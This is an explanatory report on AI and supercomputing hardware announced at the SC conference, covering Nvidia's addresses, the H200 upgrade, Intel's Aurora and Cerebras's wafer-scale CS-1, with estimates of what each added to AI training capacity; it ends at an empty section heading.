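# AI hardware announcements by Nvidia and other vendors at the SC supercomputing conference

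## The SC conference, Nvidia's presentations there and Jensen Huang's appearances

SC, the International Conference for High Performance Computing, Networking, Storage, and Analysis, is the main yearly meeting in North America for people who build and use supercomputers. The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society founded it in 1988 and still sponsor it. It takes place each November, and names such as SC19 include the year. The conference has peer-reviewed papers, tutorials and a large trade exhibition, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras have all used the week to announce processors and complete machines. High-performance computing (HPC) means running large scientific and engineering calculations, such as climate simulations. The same kinds of processor now train AI models, so an announcement at SC can give advance notice of the computing power that leading AI developers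 will soon have, though how much notice it gives varies widely.

Glenn Lockwood, who works for the storage vendor VAST Data, reports in *SC'26 recap* (2026) that SC26 brought more than 23,000 people to Chicago, over 40% more than the year before. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) gives the organisers' count of 16,500 attendees and a record 559 exhibitors for that previous year. Many attendees don't come for the papers. At SC11, which drew a little over 11,000 people, fewer than half took part in the technical programme, according to figures in *A Recap of Supercomputing* (Gianchandani, 2011).

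Vendors launch products at SC largely because their customers attend. US national laboratories order some of the world's biggest scientific machines and send staff every year. One current order is Doudna, a supercomputer that Dell and Nvidia are building for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Albertson, *High-performance computing meets AI*, 2026). A new edition of the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, also appears during the week, and the trade press attends to cover it. At SC22 the exhibition floor "had barely opened" when announcements from Nvidia, Cerebras and Hewlett Packard Enterprise started to arrive (SiliconANGLE, *Supercomputing's growing global impact sets the tone for SC22*, 2022).

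### What the numbers in a launch mean

An accelerator is a processor, usually a GPU, that does most of the arithmetic while a CPU runs the rest of the program. It is fast because it does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 28,672 small arithmetic units, or CUDA cores, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026).

The speed of those units depends on how many bits each number takes up, so a headline speed figure is close to useless without its number format. FP64, the 64-bit format, holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and much scientific simulation needs it because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precision, so AI developers use FP16, FP8 and even FP4, which can represent only 16 different values. NVIDIA's *Deep Learning AI In the Enterprise* lists the V100, Nvidia's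 top data-centre GPU of 2017, at 7.5 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP64 and 120 teraflops, 16 times as many, on its tensor cores, which are circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic.

These are also peak figures, the most the chip could do if every circuit were busy all the time. Real jobs reach a fraction of the peak, called utilisation. HPCwire's *NVIDIA Unveils 1.3 Teraflop GPU for Supercomputing* (2012) lists a peak of 27 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops) for Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a result of 17.6 petaflops on the TOP500's test, or 65% of the peak.

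High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks right beside the processor. Its capacity limits how large a model fits on a chip, and its speed limits how quickly the chip can process the model. A model with 70 billion parameters in FP16, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes before any calculation starts.

For someone trying to estimate AI training, the useful sum is a simple product:

operations in a training run = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilisation × time

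When vendors launch a chip, they normally give its peak throughput but say much less about the number of chips, which can vary from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands.

The TOP500 only partly fills that gap. It comes out every June and November and ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in FP64. This makes it a good record of which chips the HPC world has bought. By Nvidia's count, 127 of the 500 systems used its GPUs in November 2018 and 136 did a year later. But FP64 is the wrong format for AI, and entry is voluntary, so a company can build an enormous AI cluster and never appear on the list. In 2026 Lockwood titled a section of his notes "Top500 didn't change".

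### Keynotes and special addresses

The SC organisers choose a keynote speaker each year. At SC25 it was the author Thomas Koulopoulos, according to the conference's wrap-up (Diachin (2025), in *HPC Ignites*). Vendors, by contrast, arrange their own special addresses, pick the speakers and use the events to present their products. For SC18, NVIDIA (2018) asked people to register separately for a two-hour "special address" by Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, in a ballroom at the Hyatt Regency in Dallas. Huang spoke there to about 700 people, hours before the conference began.

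Most of Huang's addresses that the trade press and Nvidia have called SC keynotes were of this second kind. The one exception is the conference's own keynote, which he gave at SC11 in Seattle on 15 November 2011. SC11 (2011) billed it as the official start of the technical programme.

Huang later appeared often, but not every year. NVIDIA (2015) announced that he and Ian Buck, who runs the company's accelerated computing business, would speak at its booth that year. At SC17 in Denver he gave a full presentation, "Accelerated Computing: The Path Forward", which insideHPC's *SC17 Video Replay* (2017) carried live. He appeared again at SC18 and SC19. He took part in the SC22 address with Buck and three other colleagues, according to a company newsletter, NVIDIA's *ai news you wont want to miss* (2022), and spoke with Buck again at SC24. Buck gave the SC23 address, in the year of the H200 GPU,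 and the addresses at SC25 and SC26.

Huang appeared unannounced at SC25 in St. Louis, made a few remarks and gave away ten desktop AI computers. He was not Nvidia's chief executive during SC26. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that he stepped down on 12 November 2026, that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, filled the post, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November, three days after the conference closed.

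These talks have mostly been about chips that already existed. At SC17, Huang announced that every major computer maker and cloud company offered the V100, a GPU that Nvidia had launched six months earlier. At SC24, he described a rack of Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia had introduced eight months earlier, as "a giant virtual GPU with 1.44 AI exaFLOPs", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's SC24 special address hints at a new era in computing* (2024). That figure counts 4-bit operations, whereas the TOP500 measures exaflops in 64-bit operations.

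### The SC19 address

Huang gave his fullest SC presentation in Denver on 18 November 2019. It lasted an hour and 54 minutes by HPCwire's count, and about 1,400 people attended. Much of it consisted of demonstrations, including a NASA simulation of a Mars landing that used 150 terabytes of data. He announced a server design, a cloud service and a package of software.

The server design paired Nvidia GPUs with Arm CPUs. Nearly all smartphones use Arm's processor architecture, but almost every GPU server at the time had an x86 CPU from Intel or AMD. Nvidia offered a reference design, meaning hardware and software building blocks that other companies could copy, and a preview of its CUDA programming tools for Arm. Caulfield's *Expanding Universe for HPC, NVIDIA CEO Brings GPU Acceleration to Arm*, which is Nvidia's own account, lists Ampere, Fujitsu, Marvell, Cray and Hewlett Packard Enterprise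 among the partners. HPCwire called this "perhaps the most significant" item of the day, because the lack of a clear accelerator strategy had kept Arm out of HPC. In early tests, a team led by Oak Ridge got about eight large scientific applications running correctly on such a system in two weeks. HPCwire also pointed out Nvidia's own interest in supporting Arm, as Intel was entering the GPU business that same week.

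The partners' chips turned out to matter less than the software. Marvell dropped its general-purpose Arm server processor in 2020. Nvidia continued with Arm, and Huang said in a 2021 talk that "the time has come for the Arm model in HPC" (NVIDIA, *Buckle Up for the Industrial HPC Revolution*, 2021). That year the company announced its own Arm CPU, Grace, which is now paired with Blackwell GPUs in its main AI systems. An attentive listener could therefore have inferred from the 2019 announcement that the design of AI machines would change, but not how many would be built.

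Microsoft's NDv2 cloud service let Azure customers rent up to 800 V100 GPUs on a single fast InfiniBand network. Previously, a cluster like that took months to install. As a demonstration, Microsoft and Nvidia engineers used 64 NDv2 instances, with eight GPUs each, to train the language model BERT in roughly three hours. At their peak of 120 teraflops each, those 512 GPUs could have performed at most about 6.6 × 10^20 operations in that time.

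OpenAI published GPT-3 six months later, having trained it on V100s in a Microsoft cluster with about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, more than 400 times that ceiling. The slide in Denver had already shown the chip, the kind of network and the cloud company that OpenAI used. The largest NDv2 cluster's 800 GPUs had a combined peak of 96 petaflops on their tensor cores, and at one-third utilisation they would have needed a little under four months to train GPT-3. An observer at SC19 could therefore have calculated that a model of that size was within reach, but could not have inferred the scale of OpenAI's machine from the public offering. In May 2020 Microsoft disclosed that it had built a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's exclusive use, over twelve times as many as in the largest NDv2 cluster.

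The Magnum IO software package was meant to reduce the time GPUs sit idle because data reaches them too slowly. Files usually pass through the CPU's memory on their way from storage to the GPU. One component, GPUDirect Storage, opened a direct path between storage and GPU memory. Caulfield gives a speed-up of "up to 20x" for data processing across several servers, which is a vendor's best case and not a figure for AI training. GPUDirect Storage later became a standard part of CUDA. It affects utilisation in the product above, but the gain is probably modest for a large training run, which spends most of its time on arithmetic and on traffic between GPUs.

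Mellanox made the InfiniBand network that carried that traffic between GPUs in NDv2. Nvidia had agreed to buy the company earlier in 2019, and Huang joined Mellanox's chief executive on stage at an evening event during the conference. The purchase gave Nvidia control of the networks as well as the chips in large AI clusters, and networking has since become a growing share of what Nvidia presents at SC.

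### Flagship GPUs move to Nvidia's own conference

Earlier in the decade, Nvidia put its best new GPUs on sale at SC. The K20X came out as SC12 opened in Salt Lake City, on the same day as rival products from Intel and AMD. Nvidia had previewed the design that spring at GTC, its own developer conference, but released the specifications and the shipping product at SC. The K40, with twice the K20X's memory, followed at SC13 (NVIDIA (2013)). A year later, Nvidia announced the K80 at SC14 in New Orleans. *Nvidia Releases Next-Generation Tesla GPU Accelerators* (Burt (2014)) described it as the new flagship, with almost twice the performance of its predecessor.

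At the SC12 launch, Nvidia disclosed an unusual amount about capacity, including the chip's peak performance, the quantity delivered and the main customer. According to HPCwire, Nvidia said it had shipped 30 petaflops of K20 hardware in the previous 30 days, of which 24 petaflops (80%) were in Titan. But Titan belonged to a government laboratory running physics codes, and hardly anybody was training neural networks at that scale in 2012.

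In 2016 Nvidia began launching new generations of data-centre chips at its own conference, GTC, instead of at SC. It launched the P100 there in April 2016, the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Huang introduced the H100 in a speech about data centres as "AI factories", which Caulfield summarises in *Keynote Wrap-Up*. As far as is known, Nvidia has not given a reason for the move, but a plausible one is that its customers changed. Huang and Buck's booth talk at SC15 was already about hardware for web companies with "huge machine learning workloads", and those companies had no particular reason to wait for a supercomputing conference in November. At GTC, Nvidia also picks the date and doesn't share the day with Intel and AMD.

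Nvidia announced no new flagship GPU at SC25, and several of its main exhibits had been shown before. It had unveiled BlueField-4, a processor that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's CPU, at a GTC event in Washington the previous month. Its Quantum-X Photonics network switches dated from GTC that spring. According to Martin's *Accelerated Computing, Networking Drive Supercomputing in Age of AI*, the new announcements were largely about who would use Nvidia's technology. More than a dozen scientific computing centres were adopting NVQLink, a connection between GPUs and quantum processors. Nvidia also presented Apollo, a family of open AI models for physics and engineering.

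The only firm count of new GPUs was for RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, which was to get 2,140 Blackwell GPUs across two machines. The commercial supply was far larger. Huang touched on it in his surprise remarks, saying that Nvidia was "manufacturing supercomputers like chiclets", but he gave no figure.

For AI training, the switches were the most relevant part of the show. In a very large cluster, the plug-in optical modules that connect the network cables fail often enough to interrupt jobs, and an interrupted training run must restart from its last saved state. The photonic switches have the optics built in. Nvidia claimed that they let applications run five times longer without interruption, at 3.5 times better power efficiency. Better reliability raises utilisation, and lower network power leaves more electricity for GPUs, so both could add to real training capacity without changing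 the chip. The cloud companies Lambda and CoreWeave and the Texas Advanced Computing Center said at SC25 that they would install the switches as early as 2026. By SC26 Lambda had a large deployment running, according to NVIDIA (2026), so this was one of the SC25 announcements that proved more or less accurate.

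## The H200 at SC23 and what it added to AI training

Nvidia launched the H200 GPU on 13 November 2023, as SC23 opened in Denver, and Ian Buck presented it in the company's special address. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3e, a new and faster type of high-bandwidth memory, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (NVIDIA, 2023). The H100, which had been on sale for about a year, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. The H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth.

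Nothing else important changed. The H200 uses the same Hopper processor as the H100, and NVIDIA's data sheet lists the same peak throughput in every number format and the same maximum power, 700 watts. The FP16 peak on both chips' data sheets is 1,979 teraflops, but that figure applies only with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set those weights to zero. Developers rarely train large models that way, so the usable peak is half as high, 989 teraflops.

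Nvidia's launch publicity made the H200 look like a bigger step by comparing it with older chips. The press release lists its memory speed as 2.4 times that of the A100, a GPU from 2020. Nvidia's account of the address, *New Class of Accelerated, Efficient AI Systems Mark the Next Era* (2023), reports an 18-fold gain over "prior-generation accelerators" on models like GPT-3.

Nvidia had launched the same kind of upgrade at SC20. insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020) reported on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, up from 40 in the version released that spring, and memory bandwidth of over 2 terabytes per second. Even after moving the launch of new generations to GTC, Nvidia used SC to announce improved versions of existing chips.

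### Why more memory speeds up a running model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights out of memory. Nvidia's main claim for the H200 concerned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. In FP8, at one byte each, its weights take up 70 gigabytes. Dividing the memory speed by that size gives a ceiling on the number of decoding steps:

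H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 steps per second

H200: 4,800 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 69 steps per second

Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which either chip could do in 0.07 milliseconds at its FP8 peak without sparsity. Reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds on the H100 and 15 on the H200, so a GPU that serves one user at a time leaves its arithmetic units idle for more than 99% of the time. Jack Gold, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia intros new H200 for running large AI workloads* (2023), said at the launch that many AI jobs have to wait for data to move in and out of memory.

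Operators reduce the waste by batching, or serving many users with each read of the weights. Batching takes additional memory because the GPU keeps intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every token of every conversation. For Llama 2 70B, the cache takes up roughly 0.33 megabytes per token in FP16, or about 0.7 gigabytes for a request of a little over 2,000 tokens. After loading the weights, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 14 such requests at best, while an H200 has 71 gigabytes, enough for about 100.

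Nvidia said that the H200 would run Llama 2 70B nearly twice as fast as the H100, and its data sheet lists a speedup of 1.9 times. According to the small print, Nvidia used a batch of 8 on the H100 and a batch of 32 on the H200, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128. At equal batch sizes, the H200's faster memory could have given a speedup of at most 1.43 times. The rest came from the larger batch, whose cache would take up about 23 gigabytes in FP16 and would not fit on the H100 beside the weights.

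That is a reasonable comparison for a company that sells millions of answers, since it can run the bigger batch only on the H200. An individual user would see much less of the gain. Even the company doesn't get four times the output from four times the batch, because the GPU also has to process all those prompts. It processes the tokens of a prompt together, so the speed of that stage depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, which is the same for both.

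### The calculation for training

In training, a GPU processes thousands of tokens for each read of the weights, so arithmetic sets the pace, and the product of chips, peak throughput, utilisation and time gives the compute that a cluster delivers. A common rule of thumb puts the compute that a model needs at 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, and about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so the run needed roughly

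6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 989 teraflops, does about 4 × 10^17 operations per second at 40% utilisation. It would finish the training run in about 25 days with either H100s or H200s.

Extra memory can still help by raising utilisation. With a standard training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes to store the weight, its gradient and the running averages used to update it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, which fills 14 H100s or 8 H200s before the cluster stores any intermediate results. Spreading a model over fewer chips cuts the traffic between them. Spare memory also lets the GPUs keep intermediate results they would otherwise have to recalculate. If these savings lifted utilisation from 40% to 45%, throughput would rise by one-eighth and the run would take about 22 days.

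Nvidia has claimed much larger gains from memory before. In *Take the A100 Train*, from SC20, the company said that the A100 with more memory could speed up AI training by 1.4 times with half the GPUs. That is 2.8 times as much work per GPU from a chip with the same peak performance. Since no job can exceed 100% of the peak, the original job must have been running at less than 36% of it, and probably much less. A team can get such gains if its model barely fits on its machine, a situation that leading AI developers put a lot of engineering into avoiding.

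*Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it estimates chip sales, estimates that the extra memory also adds about $1,000 to the cost of producing an H200. At Nvidia's usual margin, that would add about $4,000 to the price. Compared with a $25,000 H100, a buyer would pay 16% more for perhaps 12.5% more training, though the percentage increase in total cost is smaller once servers and buildings are included. Epoch AI also cites an analyst firm that listed both chips at an average of $24,000 in 2024, so the real premium may have been small.

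The H200 became more useful for training after its launch because of reasoning models. OpenAI released one of the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts is ordinary decoding, which the H200 does faster than the H100, so the chip's advantage in running finished models also helps with this kind of training. If half of the GPU time in such a run went to generating attempts, and the H200 did that part 1.9 times as fast, the whole run would take about 76% as long.

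### From the announcement to the data centre

Nvidia promised to ship the H200 in the second quarter of 2024 and met that date, with Huang delivering the first system to OpenAI in person in April. Server makers could put the new chip into their existing H100 designs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had agreed to offer it on their cloud services.

Nvidia didn't say in its launch material how many H200s it would make. AI chips were scarce worldwide at the time, and Dan Miller, another analyst in TechTarget's report, wondered how a single vendor could find enough manufacturing capacity to meet demand. Nvidia has never published separate totals for the H100 and the H200, but Huang disclosed that it had sold 4 million of them combined outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI cites an analyst who expected H200s to make up most of these sales from the second half of 2024. Epoch AI estimates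 that Nvidia sold nearly 1.5 million H100s and H200s in that half-year, so if the analyst was right, more than 700,000 were H200s.

Some H200s went to Colossus, the cluster in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Musk said the enlarged cluster would include 50,000 H200s. If 200,000 GPUs could hold 40% utilisation, they would finish the 25-day Llama 2 run in about three hours. That speedup, from using 200 times as many chips, is far larger than the one-eighth gain from memory.

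A year after the launch, at SC24, Nvidia announced that a version for ordinary company server rooms was ready. NVIDIA's *Hopper Scales New Heights, Accelerating AI and HPC Applications* (2024) describes the H200 NVL as an air-cooled card for customers who can't install the power and liquid cooling that dense AI racks need. By Nvidia's account, about 70% of company racks use air cooling and draw 20 kilowatts or less. The card has the same 141 gigabytes of memory as the original H200, but its peak computing speed is about 16% lower, and at most four GPUs can be linked directly. It had almost no effect on the largest training runs. Nvidia suggested using it to run models and to fine-tune them, which means briefly training a finished model further. Server makers were to sell the card from December 2024, and its named customers included Dropbox and the University of New Mexico.

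US export rules kept the H200 out of China until December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved customers there. The Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. Epoch AI's notes list sales of the chip in China as due in 2026.

### The Grace Hopper forecast and JUPITER

At SC23, Buck did give a quantity for a different product, the GH200 or Grace Hopper, which joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU in a single module. He said that supercomputers with a combined 200 exaflops of AI performance from these modules would go into production in 2024. The largest was JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, with 93 exaflops for AI and one exaflop for scientific work.

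NVIDIA rates a server board with four GH200s at 16 petaflops, or 4 petaflops per module, which matches the Hopper GPU's FP8 peak with sparsity. At that rate, JUPITER's 93 exaflops would need about 23,500 modules, and the full 200 exaflops about 50,000. In FP16 without sparsity, the measure used in the training calculation above, 50,000 modules would peak at about 50 exaflops, a quarter of the headline figure.

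The forecast for JUPITER, Europe's largest machine, was within a few per cent of its actual size, but the machine opened at least eight months late. It has 24,000 GH200s, according to *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide* (Porter, 2025). Jülich inaugurated it in September 2025, and it passed one exaflop on the TOP500's FP64 test that November. Without JUPITER, Buck's total for 2024 drops to 107 exaflops, assuming every other machine arrived on time.

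The 200 exaflops would have added little to frontier training capacity even if they had arrived on time. The buyers were mainly public research centres, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which share their machines among many scientific projects. And 50,000 modules is about 2% of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024.

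The TOP500 list published that week gave a better clue to commercial capacity. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system built with H100s, came third with 561 petaflops. An H100 can do at most 67 teraflops in FP64, so Eagle must have had at least 8,400 of them. It probably had many more, since no machine reaches its peak on the TOP500 test.

### More chips or better chips

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter across the whole market has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the H100 as the main chip.

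These figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak 8-bit operations without sparsity. An H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100, and its better memory raises the total only if it leads customers to buy more chips.

Epoch AI also breaks sales down by chip type and quarter, which makes it possible to separate growth in numbers from improvement in the chips. These are the sums for Nvidia's AI chips, including the versions made for China:

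| Quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July to September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| July to September 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

In the year that included the H200 launch, the number of chips rose 2.7-fold but their computing power rose 2.4-fold, so the average chip got slower. Nvidia was selling large numbers of the H20, a cut-down model that met US export limits for China and counts as 0.15 of an H100. All of the growth in computing power came from the number of chips, which could not have been predicted from the H200's specifications.

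Over the following year, the number of chips sold fell 3%, while their computing power rose 2.9-fold because of Blackwell, whose B200 and B300 GPUs each count as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI infers these sales from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices, typically with a margin of error of 15 to 20% for each chip type, so the fall in volume may not be real. Errors of that size are much too small to explain the change in the source of growth.

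According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips also stayed nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over. The H200 went on sale during the flat period.

Over longer periods, increases in the number of chips and in performance per chip have contributed about equally to growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading AI machines had grown about 2.5-fold a year, with chip numbers and performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Google's recent chip shipments have grown in both number and performance per chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Google's TPU accelerators shipped through the chip designer Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled.

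Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. This is because developers also train for longer and use more of their chips on a single run, which an observer could not have learned from a chip launch.

Memory has more effect on the capacity to run models. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An upgrade like the H200 would presumably increase the capacity to run agents without increasing 8-bit computing power.

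## Intel, Cerebras and AMD: machines announced for both simulation and AI

Intel, Cerebras and AMD have each presented machines at SC as suitable for both scientific simulation and AI. Intel (2019) called this the "convergence" of the two fields. The argument is that both kinds of work consist mostly of simple arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers and need fast memory and a fast network. A national laboratory with the budget for one large machine could then use it both to run climate models and to train neural networks.

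Simulation and AI hardware compete for space on the chip, though. Simulation usually needs FP64, and an FP64 multiplier takes up many times as much silicon as an FP16 one. Simulation codes also tend to do very little arithmetic on each number they load. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) notes that the top 20 supercomputers reached only 0.5 to 3.1% of their peak on HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many such codes. Large AI training runs often reach 40% of peak.

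### Intel's Ponte Vecchio and the Aurora machine

As SC19 opened in Denver, Intel announced a GPU code-named Ponte Vecchio for simulation and AI training. The chip's main customer was Argonne National Laboratory, which wanted six of the GPUs and two Intel CPUs in every node of a new supercomputer, Aurora. SiliconANGLE (2019) expected Aurora to come online in 2021 as the first US machine to reach an exaflop.

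Ponte Vecchio consists of 47 working silicon tiles with more than 100 billion transistors in total. Small tiles are easier to make than one huge chip because a defect ruins only the tile it lands on. Intel could also choose a different manufacturing process for each kind of tile. It used EMIB to connect neighbouring tiles through a small silicon bridge underneath, and Foveros to stack tiles on top of each other. But each GPU needs every kind of tile, so a delay to one kind delays the whole product.

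Intel had planned to use its own 7-nanometre process. In July 2020 it disclosed that the process was about a year behind, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC eventually made the tiles that do the arithmetic. Aurora's CPUs were also late. Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise finished installing the hardware in June 2023, 13 months after Frontier, an AMD-based machine at Oak Ridge, passed an exaflop on the TOP500.

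Aurora entered the TOP500 at SC23 in second place, with 585 petaflops from half of the planned system, according to TOP500. In May 2024 it reached 1.012 exaflops with 87% of its nodes running. Tom's Hardware lists its power draw at 38.7 megawatts, 70% more than Frontier's, while its performance was 16% lower. Aurora achieved 51% of its peak performance, compared with 70% for Frontier. Argonne opened the machine to researchers in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). The node design presented at SC19 was right, but the date given there was at least three years too early.

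### The trillion-parameter model

At SC23, Intel said it was working with Argonne and other partners on AI models for science "at scales of more than 1 trillion parameters". Intel said that Aurora could handle a model of that size on 64 nodes, and that Argonne had run four copies side by side on 256 nodes. SiliconANGLE's *Intel details supercomputing milestones, upcoming AI chips at SC23* (2023) opened with this result.

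At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes of memory, and the GPUs in 64 nodes have 49. The demonstration therefore showed that such a model fits and that the software runs. It was a long way from a finished model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the most from a given amount of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter, which here means 20 trillion tokens:

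6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The 384 GPUs in 64 nodes have a combined FP16 peak of about 320 petaflops. At 40% utilisation, they would need 30 years. The whole of Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a version of the TOP500 test that allows low-precision arithmetic. At that speed, it would need four months, during which no one else could use the machine.

Argonne has so far produced a much smaller model. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* gives the project's range as 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and reports one completed model, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. In a September talk also titled *AuroraGPT*, Thakur (2025) still listed a 70-billion-parameter model as a later step. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of what Meta had used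 for Llama 2 70B before SC23 opened.

Aurora could do that many operations in about two hours at its HPL-MxP speed, so a shortage of hardware doesn't explain the small model. More likely causes are the time it took to get the software working and the need to share the machine with hundreds of other projects. Intel engineers later showed that the software can work at scale. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model they trained on 4 trillion tokens, with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active for each token. It averaged 67.0 on nine benchmarks, against 68.5 for OLMoE, a public model with the same design. They also trained a model with 220 billion parameters on up to 6,144 GPUs, about a tenth of the machine, and lost only about 10% of the ideal speed. They stopped training it at 100 billion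 tokens because they only wanted to test scaling.

Aurora has done better with AI models that work on scientific data. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AERIS Earth systems model pushes AI for science to new heights* describes a weather and climate model that researchers trained on Aurora to forecast beyond the usual 10-day limit. The training code sustained about 10 exaflops in low precision on nearly the full machine. This is the best evidence for Intel's convergence argument, because a simulation laboratory used its simulation machine for serious AI work. It did not add to the computing power of the companies that train the largest language models.

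### Intel's later accelerators

Intel hedged on using one chip for both simulation and AI. A month after SC19, it bought Habana Labs, whose Gaudi accelerators are only for neural networks. At SC23, Intel showed both Gaudi and Ponte Vecchio. Stability AI, the AI company it named as an anchor customer, was getting a machine with Gaudi2 chips rather than Ponte Vecchio.

Intel intended Falcon Shores to combine the two lines. In March 2023 it cancelled Rialto Bridge, the direct successor to Ponte Vecchio. It also dropped a plan to put CPU cores in Falcon Shores before presenting the chip at SC23 as its next GPU for AI and HPC. On an earnings call in January 2025, Intel said it would use Falcon Shores only for internal testing and not sell it, so customers would have to wait for another design, Jaguar Shores (Fortune (2025)). Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then interim co-chief executive, conceded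 on the call that Intel was not yet in the cloud AI market "in a meaningful way", as Data Center Dynamics reported. Argonne chose Nvidia for its next large AI machines, announced in October 2025, one of which is to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

At SC26 Intel showed the D270, a GPU code-named Crescent Island. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) had presented the design that August as a chip for running AI agents. The GPU uses LPDDR5x, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM. Intel's own card has 160 gigabytes of it, and other manufacturers can fit up to 480. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives the memory speed as 1.5 terabytes per second, less than a third of the H200's.

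Intel still promotes the D270 for simulation. Each of its 32 cores can do 64 FP64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, eight times as many as in the previous design. That comes to roughly 10 teraflops if the chip runs at 2.5 gigahertz, about a fifth of Ponte Vecchio's figure. HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (2026) reports that it averaged 4.5 times the performance of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in financial calculations, but only 1.12 times the throughput in AI tests. The Nvidia card is a workstation product with very little FP64 hardware, which may explain much of the difference. Intel also promoted a coming 256-core server CPU the same week (Udinmwen, *Intel wants to change how supercomputers operate with emerging technologies*, 2026). Neither product is a candidate for training the largest models.

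### Cerebras and the wafer-size processor

Cerebras, a start-up founded in 2016, unveiled its CS-1 computer at SC19, two days after Intel's announcement. A chip factory normally prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 of these copies joined in a square of 462 square centimetres and runs wires across the gaps between them. The resulting chip has almost 400,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of its own memory and a direct link to its four neighbours.

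The CS-1 keeps all its data on one piece of silicon, while a GPU cluster spends time and energy moving data off the chip to HBM or another GPU. Rocki and colleagues calculate that the CS-1's memory can move three bytes for every arithmetic operation. On ordinary machines in 2016, a processor could do hundreds of operations in the time it took to load one number.

On-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM, which limits the CS-1 to 18 gigabytes in all. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters, if the memory holds nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-2, from the same year, had 1.5 billion.

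Argonne had adopted the CS-1 by the time it launched, according to Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Gets a New Home*. The laboratory's Rick Stevens liked the compiler, which automatically spreads a neural network over the cores. He told Fortune (2019) that supercomputers had tools for that too, but "nothing turnkey the way the CS-1 is".

### The test against the Joule supercomputer

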